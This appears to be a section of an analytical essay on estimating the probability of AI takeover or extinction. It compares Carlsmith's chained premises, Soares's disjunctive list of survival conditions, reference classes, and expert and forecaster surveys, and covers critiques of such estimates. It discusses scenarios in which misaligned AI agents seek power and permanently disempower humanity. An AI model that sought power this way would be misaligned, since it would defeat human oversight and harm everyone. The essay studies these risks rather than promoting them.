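### Long chains of conditions

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He gave a probability to each of the six premises described earlier, assuming each time that the previous ones were true:

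| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
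| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He gave the third premise only 40% partly because training heavily against visible power-seeking might do much to solve the problem. He doubted the fifth because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, is still far from a complete loss of control.

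To compare this with the 30% chance of takeover in the invented example, we have to leave out the first premise, about whether the technology arrives, and the last, about how bad a takeover would be. Multiplying the probabilities of the middle four gives about 8%. The comparison is imperfect because Carlsmith's agents need to beat the best people only at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

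Small changes to the premises' probabilities have a large effect on their product. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the product from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 2%. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

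In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages tends to give answers that are too low. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning gave him a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

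Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened when they estimate the later ones, so their estimates are too low. They also overlook other routes to the same result. And they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable. If someone won't go above 80% for any stage, ten stages give at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, even if every stage is almost certain.

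Failing to update matters here for the same reason as in the earlier example of a race between developers. If misaligned AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, we would have learned that developers deploy dangerous systems and that earlier warnings hadn't stopped them. That should raise our probability that things get worse.

Carlsmith was aware of these problems. His probabilities are explicitly conditional, and he calls their product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build dangerous agents out of scientific curiosity. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. He also tried a version with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%. This again gives about 5%, but it is a weak check because he already knew the answer to the longer version.

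Several readers of Yudkowsky's post disliked the word "fallacy". Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and one reader who had taken part in a forecasting tournament remembered the best forecasters doing it all the time. Merging the steps isn't necessarily safer. As Carlsmith points out, a short argument can leave unstated some conditions that people would consider in a longer one. An estimate shouldn't be rejected just because it has many steps, but it is worth checking whether the person who made it would ever give a step a probability as high as 95%.

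### When survival is the long list

A long list can also push the estimate of disaster up, if the list describes what people need to survive. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI in our lifetimes at more than 90%. He calls ruin disjunctive, which means that any one of many failures would be enough to cause it. He lists about fifteen things that need to go right, in three groups:

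- **The state of the world.** For example, some plan for using AGI to prevent disaster must exist, and a leading developer must know of it and have enough time to carry it out.
- **Alignment research.** Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- **The developer itself.** Its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology.

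Soares doesn't give these conditions separate probabilities. If there were fifteen independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met, the chance of survival would be 4%. It would be 21% at 90% each and 46% at 95% each. A reader who avoids giving any single condition an extreme probability will therefore find ruin very likely after reading Soares's list and very unlikely after reading one like Carlsmith's.

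Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. A society able to meet one of them is more likely to meet the others. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity handles AGI very competently, in which case each of fifteen conditions has a 99% chance. Otherwise each has an 80% chance. The chance of survival is:

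(0.2 × 0.99¹⁵) + (0.8 × 0.8¹⁵) ≈ 20%

The conditions have an average chance of about 84%. Treating them as independent and raising that average to the fifteenth power would give only 7%. Making the list longer would lower the 20% only slowly, because nearly all of it comes from the futures in which humanity is competent. Soares also places his main hope in humanity becoming much more competent about AGI than it has been about other things. He doubts it will, and cites the American government's early response to COVID-19, which included restrictions on private testing. His confidence therefore depends much more on one judgement about competence than on the number of conditions.

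One reader pointed out that the list also leaves out a step, because it assumes that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, replied that human scientific ability is a by-product of evolution and should be easy to beat. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about the game of Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. Bensinger called this a strong hint rather than a proof. Go has fixed rules and needs no factories, and people weren't trying to switch the program off, so a tree should give this step its own branch.

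### Splitting an outcome makes it look likelier

People tend to give an outcome more probability when someone divides it into specific stories, which psychologists call unpacking. Someone might put the chance that AGI goes badly at 30%. If we ask them separately about a takeover, a coup, an engineered pandemic, a slow loss of influence and anything else, their answers might add up to 50%. The increase is sometimes justified, since the list may remind them of a danger they had forgotten. But the comparison is unfair if we unpack the bad outcomes and leave "it goes well" as a single item.

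Yudkowsky warns that being able to invent fifteen hopeful stories about AGI doesn't make a good outcome more likely, because the many ways to fail are not listed in the same detail. His warning accompanies *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a market on the prediction site Manifold where traders bet on why AGI turned out well, assuming that it does. The market lists more than a dozen explanations, such as alignment being easier than Yudkowsky expects (15%) or AI successfully doing the alignment research (13%). One option is a joke that reality is impressed by long lists of good outcomes and gives them more probability. It was priced at 3%, higher than several serious explanations.

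The prices also depend on which explanations are on the list. The option for anything not listed stood at 8%. In another version of the market, users could submit their own answers, and the leading one, at 15%, was that people create a "truth economy", an idea that one user was promoting. Both markets divide up only the futures that go well, so their prices don't measure how likely such a future is.

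The probability of a good outcome also depends on how "good" is defined. In Yudkowsky's market, an outcome is okay only if it achieves at least 20% of the value that the best use of AI could have achieved, and people alive now escape death and other awful fates. Some readers asked why a flourishing civilisation spanning hundreds of galaxies should count as a failure if it fell short of 20%. If the threshold were 1%, a trader with the same expectations about the future might put the chance of an okay outcome much higher.

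Giving every possibility the same probability doesn't avoid these problems, because choosing the possibilities is itself an assumption that determines the answer. If the categories are extinction and survival, extinction gets 50%. If they are total unaligned victory, near miss, human victory and nobody in control, each gets 25%. Treating every number of survivors from zero to many billions as equally likely would make extinction almost impossible. Giving each person an independent 50% chance of survival would mean that about half of humanity would almost certainly live.

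The first row of Growiec and Prettner's inputs has the same weakness. They call it "radically agnostic" because it puts 50% on every branch, and it gives a 19% chance of doom. Without their fourth question, it would give 12.5%, so the result depends on which questions they include rather than on evidence about AI.

### Sorting futures by value, control or deaths

Two people can also divide up the future along different lines, which makes their estimates hard to compare. Soares and Bensinger sorted futures by how good they are, without asking who is in control. They used seven bins:

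| Bin | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations |
| Pretty good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious meh | Less than that, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
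| Unconscious meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but not close to the worst possible |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

These bins don't correspond to the three outcomes, and a human victory could fall into almost any of them. A total unaligned victory might be unconscious meh if the AI fills space with paperclips, or weak dystopia if it creates workers that suffer. On a fussy view of value like those described earlier, a single happy solar system would count only as conscious meh.

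They distributed probability over the bins separately for several scenarios, to keep the question of who ends up in control separate from how well they use it. For the scenario where people never develop superintelligence, Soares gave a 50% chance that aliens would eventually overpower them, 30% that an AI built by aliens would, and 20% that people would keep control of their part of the universe. For the scenario where people solve every problem involved in aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want, Soares expected utopia.

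One reader objected that this last answer is true by definition, because a machine that does what people ideally want will produce good results. Bensinger agreed that disagreements about that scenario would mostly be about words, but expected real disagreement about misaligned AI. He took "misaligned" to cover any AI that permanently takes control and does something other than exactly what people wanted, whether the difference is small or huge. That puts near misses and total unaligned victories in the same scenario. To separate them, we would need to estimate the share of near misses, as in the tree.

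In 2023 Christiano published several overlapping estimates. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. This was made up of 15% for AI that people build and 7% for a later takeover by AI that other AI has built. He gave a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 points from takeovers and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within the same ten years. That figure is the sum of three parts:

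22% (takeover) + 9% (deaths from other causes) + 15% (other irreversible mistakes) = 46%

The last 15% includes permanent dystopias, unwise commitments and people driving themselves crazy. The 20% chance of mass death is not an extra part, because the 22% and the 9% already include it. Rearranged so that nothing overlaps, his figures look like this:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most people die | 11% |
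| AI takeover, and most people survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die | 9% |
| No takeover and most people survive, but the future is ruined | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

This is approximate, because the figures for deaths and for a ruined future cover ten years, while the 22% also includes later takeovers. The 22% combines total unaligned victories and near misses, and Christiano doesn't say how he would divide it. Many of the futures in the 15% would count as human victories that go badly. He also warns that his numbers change from day to day, and that "46%" could as easily be 33% or 66%.

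Growiec and Prettner list Christiano among people whose p(doom) is about 50%, and say the term typically means the probability of human extinction this century. The 50% is probably his 46% rounded up, and most of that 46% covers futures where people survive. His probability that most people die was less than half as large, and it includes outcomes short of extinction.

A forum essay argues that the word "doom" causes this kind of confusion in general. Its author used to privately put the chance of doom at 12%, but says the word covers seven different outcomes. In one, machines do everything better than people, who feel useless. In another, wars and falling birth rates shrink the population while governments invest in machines instead. In a third, an AI species kills everyone and settles the universe. If that species were much like us, the author would value its future at perhaps 70% of what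 people could have achieved. Someone else might give the same 12% but mean a universe of worthless paperclips, and the two might want very different policies. Similarly, someone in 1900 could have expected harm from burning coal without wanting to ban engines.

### Starting from past cases

Instead of building an estimate from arguments, we can start with how often similar things have happened. Forecasters call a set of similar cases a reference class. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, compared superhuman AGI with six of them. For each, he estimated the chance of extinction or a serious failure, the share of resources that the newcomer takes, or both. The table gives his weighted averages over 50 years, except where it shows a range:

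| What AGI is compared with | Extinction or serious failure | Share of resources, or chance of transforming society |
|---|---|---|
| A new and more capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other threats that people say could cause extinction | 0.005% | Not estimated |
| Governments and companies | Not estimated | 20% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening or important | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 34–69% |
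| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | Not estimated |

He combined these in several ways. The chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 0.01% to about 17%, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. The share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages from about 16% to 26%.

The figure for control is an expected share of resources, not the probability of a takeover. An expected share of 20% could mean a 20% chance that AI controls everything and an 80% chance that it controls nothing, or it could mean that AI will certainly control a fifth of everything, in which case people might still be in charge. Freitas-Groff expects the total existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, to lie somewhere between his figures for extinction and control. None of his classes measures how often an AI that took over would have nearly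 human goals, so we can't use them to divide takeovers between near misses and total unaligned victories.

All the analogies are weak. The comparison with species includes the large animals that died out soon after people reached their part of the world, up to 67% of them in the worst case. But those animals had no influence over what people were like, whereas developers at least partly choose what an AI is like. Governments and companies are more powerful than any individual, but they are made up of people and may be less intelligent than a superhuman AGI. Asteroids may be a poor guide to a threat that can plan. The estimate for present AI systems extrapolates from ordinary accidents to one that kills eight billion people, and Freitas-Groff himself calls the fit poor.

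Earlier inventions look like the most natural comparison, but none has caused extinction, and if one had, nobody would be here to count it. Freitas-Groff therefore starts from a standard prior, called Beta(0.5, 0.5), and updates it on the inventions that people have survived. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinction, the chance that the next one causes extinction is:

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

Counting seven threatening inventions gives about 6%, and counting 81 gives about 0.6%. These are close to the ends of the range Freitas-Groff reports for this class. The estimate depends on how inventions are counted, for instance whether nuclear weapons are one invention or several.

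Critics of this method call it "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep offering the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are better than others, and that it helps to know which ones a high estimate depends on. The comparison with humans' effect on other animals gives the most worrying results. Most of the others don't support a chance of doom above 50%, though several suggest one too high to dismiss.

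He recommends starting from the result and updating it on arguments specific to AI. Suppose someone thinks the evidence they have seen is five times as likely if AGI will cause extinction as if it won't. If they start at 4%, the odds rise from 1:24 to 5:24, a probability of about 17%. If they start at 0.03%, the same evidence raises the probability to only about 0.15%.

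## What experts and forecasters estimate

In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. All were due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. These estimates roughly combine the probabilities of total unaligned victories, near misses and futures with nobody in control, but they also include disasters that need not involve misaligned AI, such as a nuclear war.

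The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more, which helps explain why the mean is well above the median. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak, at −0.25.

Respondents also read the question in different ways, so the 25% is the middle of a set of answers to several slightly different questions. One put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, but did not assume that disempowerment would make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like us were left. A third excluded futures in which people deliberately hand power to a successor species that shares many of their values. One asked how much control most of us have over our own time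 even now.

Critics objected to the choice of guests. One said the organisers had drawn heavily on a single cluster of like-minded organisations, which the critic guessed represents about 30% of thinking about AI safety. The cluster's best-known members had also written memos for attendees, and several memos urged more attention to human takeovers. In the survey, 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for that problem. The organisers replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. Another critic pointed out that people who think AGI is far off seldom become leaders in AI safety.

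### A panel that counts deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts). In the round that closed in June 2026, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the figures are 5% and 10%.

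Someone who thought these two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. But this is a forecast of deaths, not of who ends up in control. It would count a plague that terrorists designed with AI and that killed a billion people, although people might remain in charge afterwards, but not an AI takeover that killed no one.

The same panel made one of the few forecasts relevant to who might hold power in a human victory. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian by the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three will. But most authoritarian governments eventually fall or change, so these figures don't estimate the chance of permanent rule by a few people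 with obedient AI.

### Individual estimates

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the probability at ">10% within the next decade". He considers the risk from present models low and worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

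Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, gave a figure for takeover instead. Replying to a reader in 2026, he put an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He also said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's estimates of what would follow, which include a 25% chance of extinction. Together these give:

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9%

Shlegeris and Hubinger may hold similar views about extinction, even though Shlegeris's 35% sounds far more pessimistic than Hubinger's figure. The comparison is rough because Greenblatt counts extinctions up to 300 years after a takeover, while Hubinger's estimate stops after a decade.

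Other well-known estimates are vaguer. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and that Amodei sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase could cover a dictatorship, a pandemic or an AI takeover. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance that AI leads to extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high".

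The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are much more pessimistic. Soares put the probability of ruin from misaligned AI in our lifetimes above 90%. The title of his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses near certainty, but only about what happens if someone builds superintelligence. A reply, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, gives an estimate of 2.6%.

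Some polls reported in 2026 measured attitudes without asking for a probability of any particular outcome. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, 61% thought the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe was at least as high as they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. Because that limit could be 1% for one person and 30% for another, the result doesn't show how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was.

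### Five outcomes from 2,778 researchers

Most surveys ask only about disaster. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts also asked AI researchers about good and middling results. It surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They spread 100% of their probability over five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, assuming that machines eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives these results:

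| Long-run impact | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, for instance if people soon flourish far more | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, for instance if humanity dies out | 5% | 9% |

Only the means form a probability distribution. The medians add up to 75%, because each is the middle answer for one outcome and the five need not come from the same respondent. On average, researchers gave good outcomes a 52% chance and bad ones 27%.

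These figures can't be converted into the three outcomes because the categories don't specify who is in control. Rule by a kindly AI might count as good overall, and a human tyranny as extremely bad. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz approves of being very uncertain but thinks expecting a neutral result makes little sense. If the researchers meant neutral as an average of very good and very bad futures, they could have put their probability on those two extremes instead.

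AI Impacts also asked researchers one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16% among those asked whether future AI advances would cause this. Among those asked whether it would happen within 100 years, the median was also 5% and the mean was 14%. Those asked whether it would result from people's inability to control advanced AI gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19%.

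That last result is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to disaster, so it can't be more probable than the disaster as a whole. Different people answered each question, and many probably chose round numbers, so a small shift in opinion could move the median from 5% to 10%. Naming a cause may also have made the disaster easier to imagine, as in the earlier examples of unpacking.

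These answers predate most of the progress that now worries researchers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further round in 2024, with results "coming soon".

### Earlier experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risks from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI causes human extinction by 2100, AI experts 3%, experts on nuclear and biological risks 2%, and general experts on existential risk 4.75%, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

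Participants disagreed much more than the medians show. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

In a 2021 survey, leading AI safety and governance researchers estimated how an existential catastrophe from AI would happen if there were one. On average, they gave 16% to a single system that rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over, 16% to many systems that acquire unintended goals and seize power, 18% to a gradual loss of control to AI that pursues imperfect targets, 26% to war and misuse, and 25% to everything else. Because these estimates assume a catastrophe, they don't measure how likely one is.

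### How the figures fit the three outcomes

The table sorts the main estimates by what they measure. Few of them match any one of the three outcomes.

| Who and when | What they estimated | Figure | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover within ten years | About 35% | Total unaligned victory and near misses together |
| Soares, 2022 | Ruin from misaligned AI in our lifetimes | Over 90% | Mostly total unaligned victory, with some near misses |
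| *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* | Doom from misaligned AI | 2.6% | The same |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% (median) | Both kinds of AI control, and nobody in control |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment because of AI | 5% or 10% (medians) | The same, but only if AI is the cause |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone within a decade | Over 10% | Mostly total unaligned victory |
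| Hinton | AI causes extinction | 10–20% | Total unaligned victory, or nobody in control |
| Nanda, 2026 | AI leads to extinction | At least 10% | The same |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) | The same |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) | The same |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% (median) | Any outcome, including human victory |
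| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Any outcome, including a bad human victory |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Good or extremely good long-run impact | 52% (sum of means) | Mostly human victory, perhaps with some benevolent AI rule |
| Expert panel, 2026 | At least two more large economies become authoritarian by 2040, if progress is rapid | About 25% (median) | A possible step towards human victory with rule by a few |

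These differences explain some of the gap between high and low estimates. If the Summit attendees' entire 25% consisted of AI takeovers and, as Greenblatt estimates, a quarter of takeovers led to extinction, their figure for extinction would be about 6%. That is close to the 4.75% that experts on existential risk gave in 2022, but the superforecasters' estimate is still far lower.

Hardly anyone estimates near misses separately. Estimates of takeover, like Christiano's 22%, combine them with total unaligned victories, and estimates of extinction exclude near misses that people survive. The 2021 survey comes closest to separating them, because the AI in its gradual scenario pursues targets somewhat related to what people want. Researchers gave that scenario 18 of the 50 points they assigned to the three kinds of takeover, or 36%. Most of that 36% would still be total unaligned victories, because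 an AI that tries to reduce reported crime, regardless of whether anyone is safe, is far from human values. Some of the catastrophes that researchers classed as "everything else" could also be near misses.

There is even less evidence on suffering risks, since none of these surveys or individuals gives a separate figure for them. A forecast of deaths would not count a future of endless torment if its victims stayed alive. AI Impacts' "extremely bad" category includes such a future, but its only example is extinction, and Grace and colleagues suspect that most respondents were thinking of extinction or disempowerment. Tomasik's one in a million is a threshold from a rough calculation, not an estimate.

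### Who answers

AI Impacts found its respondents through lists of published authors, which avoids selecting people for their views. But only 15% of those it contacted replied, even though it offered $50. A commenter on a post by AI Impacts pointed out that expert surveys typically get a 26% response rate and usually pay far less. Grace and colleagues reply that larger surveys get lower response rates, and that about 10% would be normal for one sent to over 20,000 people.

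A low response rate distorts the results only if people's views affect whether they reply. In an invented example, 30% of all AI researchers give extinction at least a 10% chance, and they are twice as likely as the others to take part. Their share of the respondents would be:

(0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7) ≈ 46%

The actual figures for the three questions about extinction were between 41% and 51%, so a bias of this size could make a minority view look like an even split. Grace and colleagues looked for such a bias and found no sign of a large one. The invitation revealed little about the subject, most groups replied at similar rates, and only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These checks make a large bias less likely, but they don't measure the opinions of people who never answered.

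Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. They may have recognized the danger by thinking about it, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried. The same uncertainty applies to the Summit attendees, who have made the subject their career.

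A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* suggests that people may give lower estimates if their names will appear beside them, and that knowing who runs a survey may influence their answers.

### What the question says

Estimates can depend heavily on how a question is asked. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of the odds of rare events gave answers nearly a million times lower. AI researchers might be less easily swayed, but the framing of a question affects their answers too. In 2023 they gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but didn't expect machines to be able to do every job until 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

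In the summer of 2024, University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Only 3% gave priority to existential risks, which Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents as a very different story from the usual one. In the same survey, 54% saw more benefits than risks and only 9% saw more risks than benefits (Tech Brew, 2025). These results are compatible with AI Impacts' figures, since someone could give extinction a 5% chance, consider AI good on balance, and still worry most about disinformation because it is already happening. However, asking directly about extinction makes people consider something they might never have brought up. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich criticises AI Impacts on these grounds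 for framing its questions from an existential-risk perspective.

Estimates of the chance of an AI "catastrophe" depend on how the word is defined. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. They counted a financial loss of over $100 billion as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel would call the same loss a "major harm event", and its median expert gives such an event a 62% chance by 2050. The panel puts the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1% at most, so the 272 experts could seem far more pessimistic than the panel to a reader who didn't know their definition.

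Wording can cause problems even for careful forecasters. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an error in the panel's first report, which the institute corrected. The report had treated panellists' answers as ordinary probabilities, when they were predictions of how the panel itself would later judge events. On another question, panellists gave a 50% chance that America, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

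### No score to check

We usually judge forecasters by their track record, but nobody has one for predicting human extinction. The 2022 tournament offers a partial test, because participants also answered questions about the next few years, and 38 of these had known answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. That doesn't help us choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

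More of the tournament's questions will have answers by 2030. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. If they do, their views would deserve more weight, though skill at predicting the next eight years might not extend to the rest of the century. Several of the people quoted here expect the danger to arrive within ten years, so the test could come too late to be useful.

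## Whether such estimates are too speculative to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore probabilities like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody has a sound method for producing them or can tell which forecasters to trust. They accept that people can sensibly give probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to forecasting as an academic activity. But they think a government must justify limiting people's freedom with more than a guess.

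### Why the numbers are hard to defend

A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to similar past cases. Car insurers do this, and using a different set of accident records might change their estimate by 20%. But there are no past cases of human extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction ranged from 0.01% to about 17%, depending on the reference class. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would be based on today's systems rather than the future ones that worry people.

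A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed a giant asteroid hitting the Earth, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impacts become rarer as their energy increases, so they can extrapolate to the large ones. Data from nuclear tests helps them work out how much dust would ruin farming worldwide. No such theory connects an AI's abilities to the chance that people lose control of it.

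Without cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons people gave in the 2022 tournament and found the sort of speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. The estimates also differed by a factor of at least 100 between the more worried AI experts and the less worried superforecasters.

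A track record might show whose judgement to trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it couldn't reveal someone who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%. They forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so the exaggeration affects only one forecast in a hundred and barely changes the score. If ε is the 1% floor, the number of forecasts it takes to tell the two apart is roughly 1/ε⁴ with a logarithmic scoring rule and 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score, which squares each error:

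1/0.01⁴ = 100 million

1/0.01⁶ = 1 trillion

The problem is easier than this suggests, because most of the noise comes from comparing forecasts of different events. Suppose both people forecast the same 1,000 rare events, with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%. About five would happen, while the exaggerator's forecasts would imply ten. The better forecaster would get the higher score about 90% of the time. Such a test is feasible, but skill at predicting other rare events might not carry over to superintelligence.

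Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and those who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict AI.

### Declining to give a number

A government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. If *p* is the chance without the rule, the expected saving is:

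0.1 × *p* × $10 trillion = *p* × $1 trillion

The rule is worth adopting if the risk, *p*, is above 1%. A government that rejects it is therefore acting as if the risk were below 1%, even if it never states an estimate.

A government could still reject the rule for reasons other than cost. Narayanan and Kapoor think a state should not restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But building a dangerous AI also imposes a risk on people who reasonably object to it. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. If allowing development and restricting it both need a justification, the lack of a reliable probability doesn't favour either.

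One reader of the 2024 essay raised a similar objection to its claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single probability of doom doesn't tell them. For an asteroid, we can estimate the risk if nobody does anything and then estimate how much a defence would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway.

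In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. They don't consider nuclear war speculative, because its probability mostly reflects how events might unfold, which more observation is unlikely to settle.

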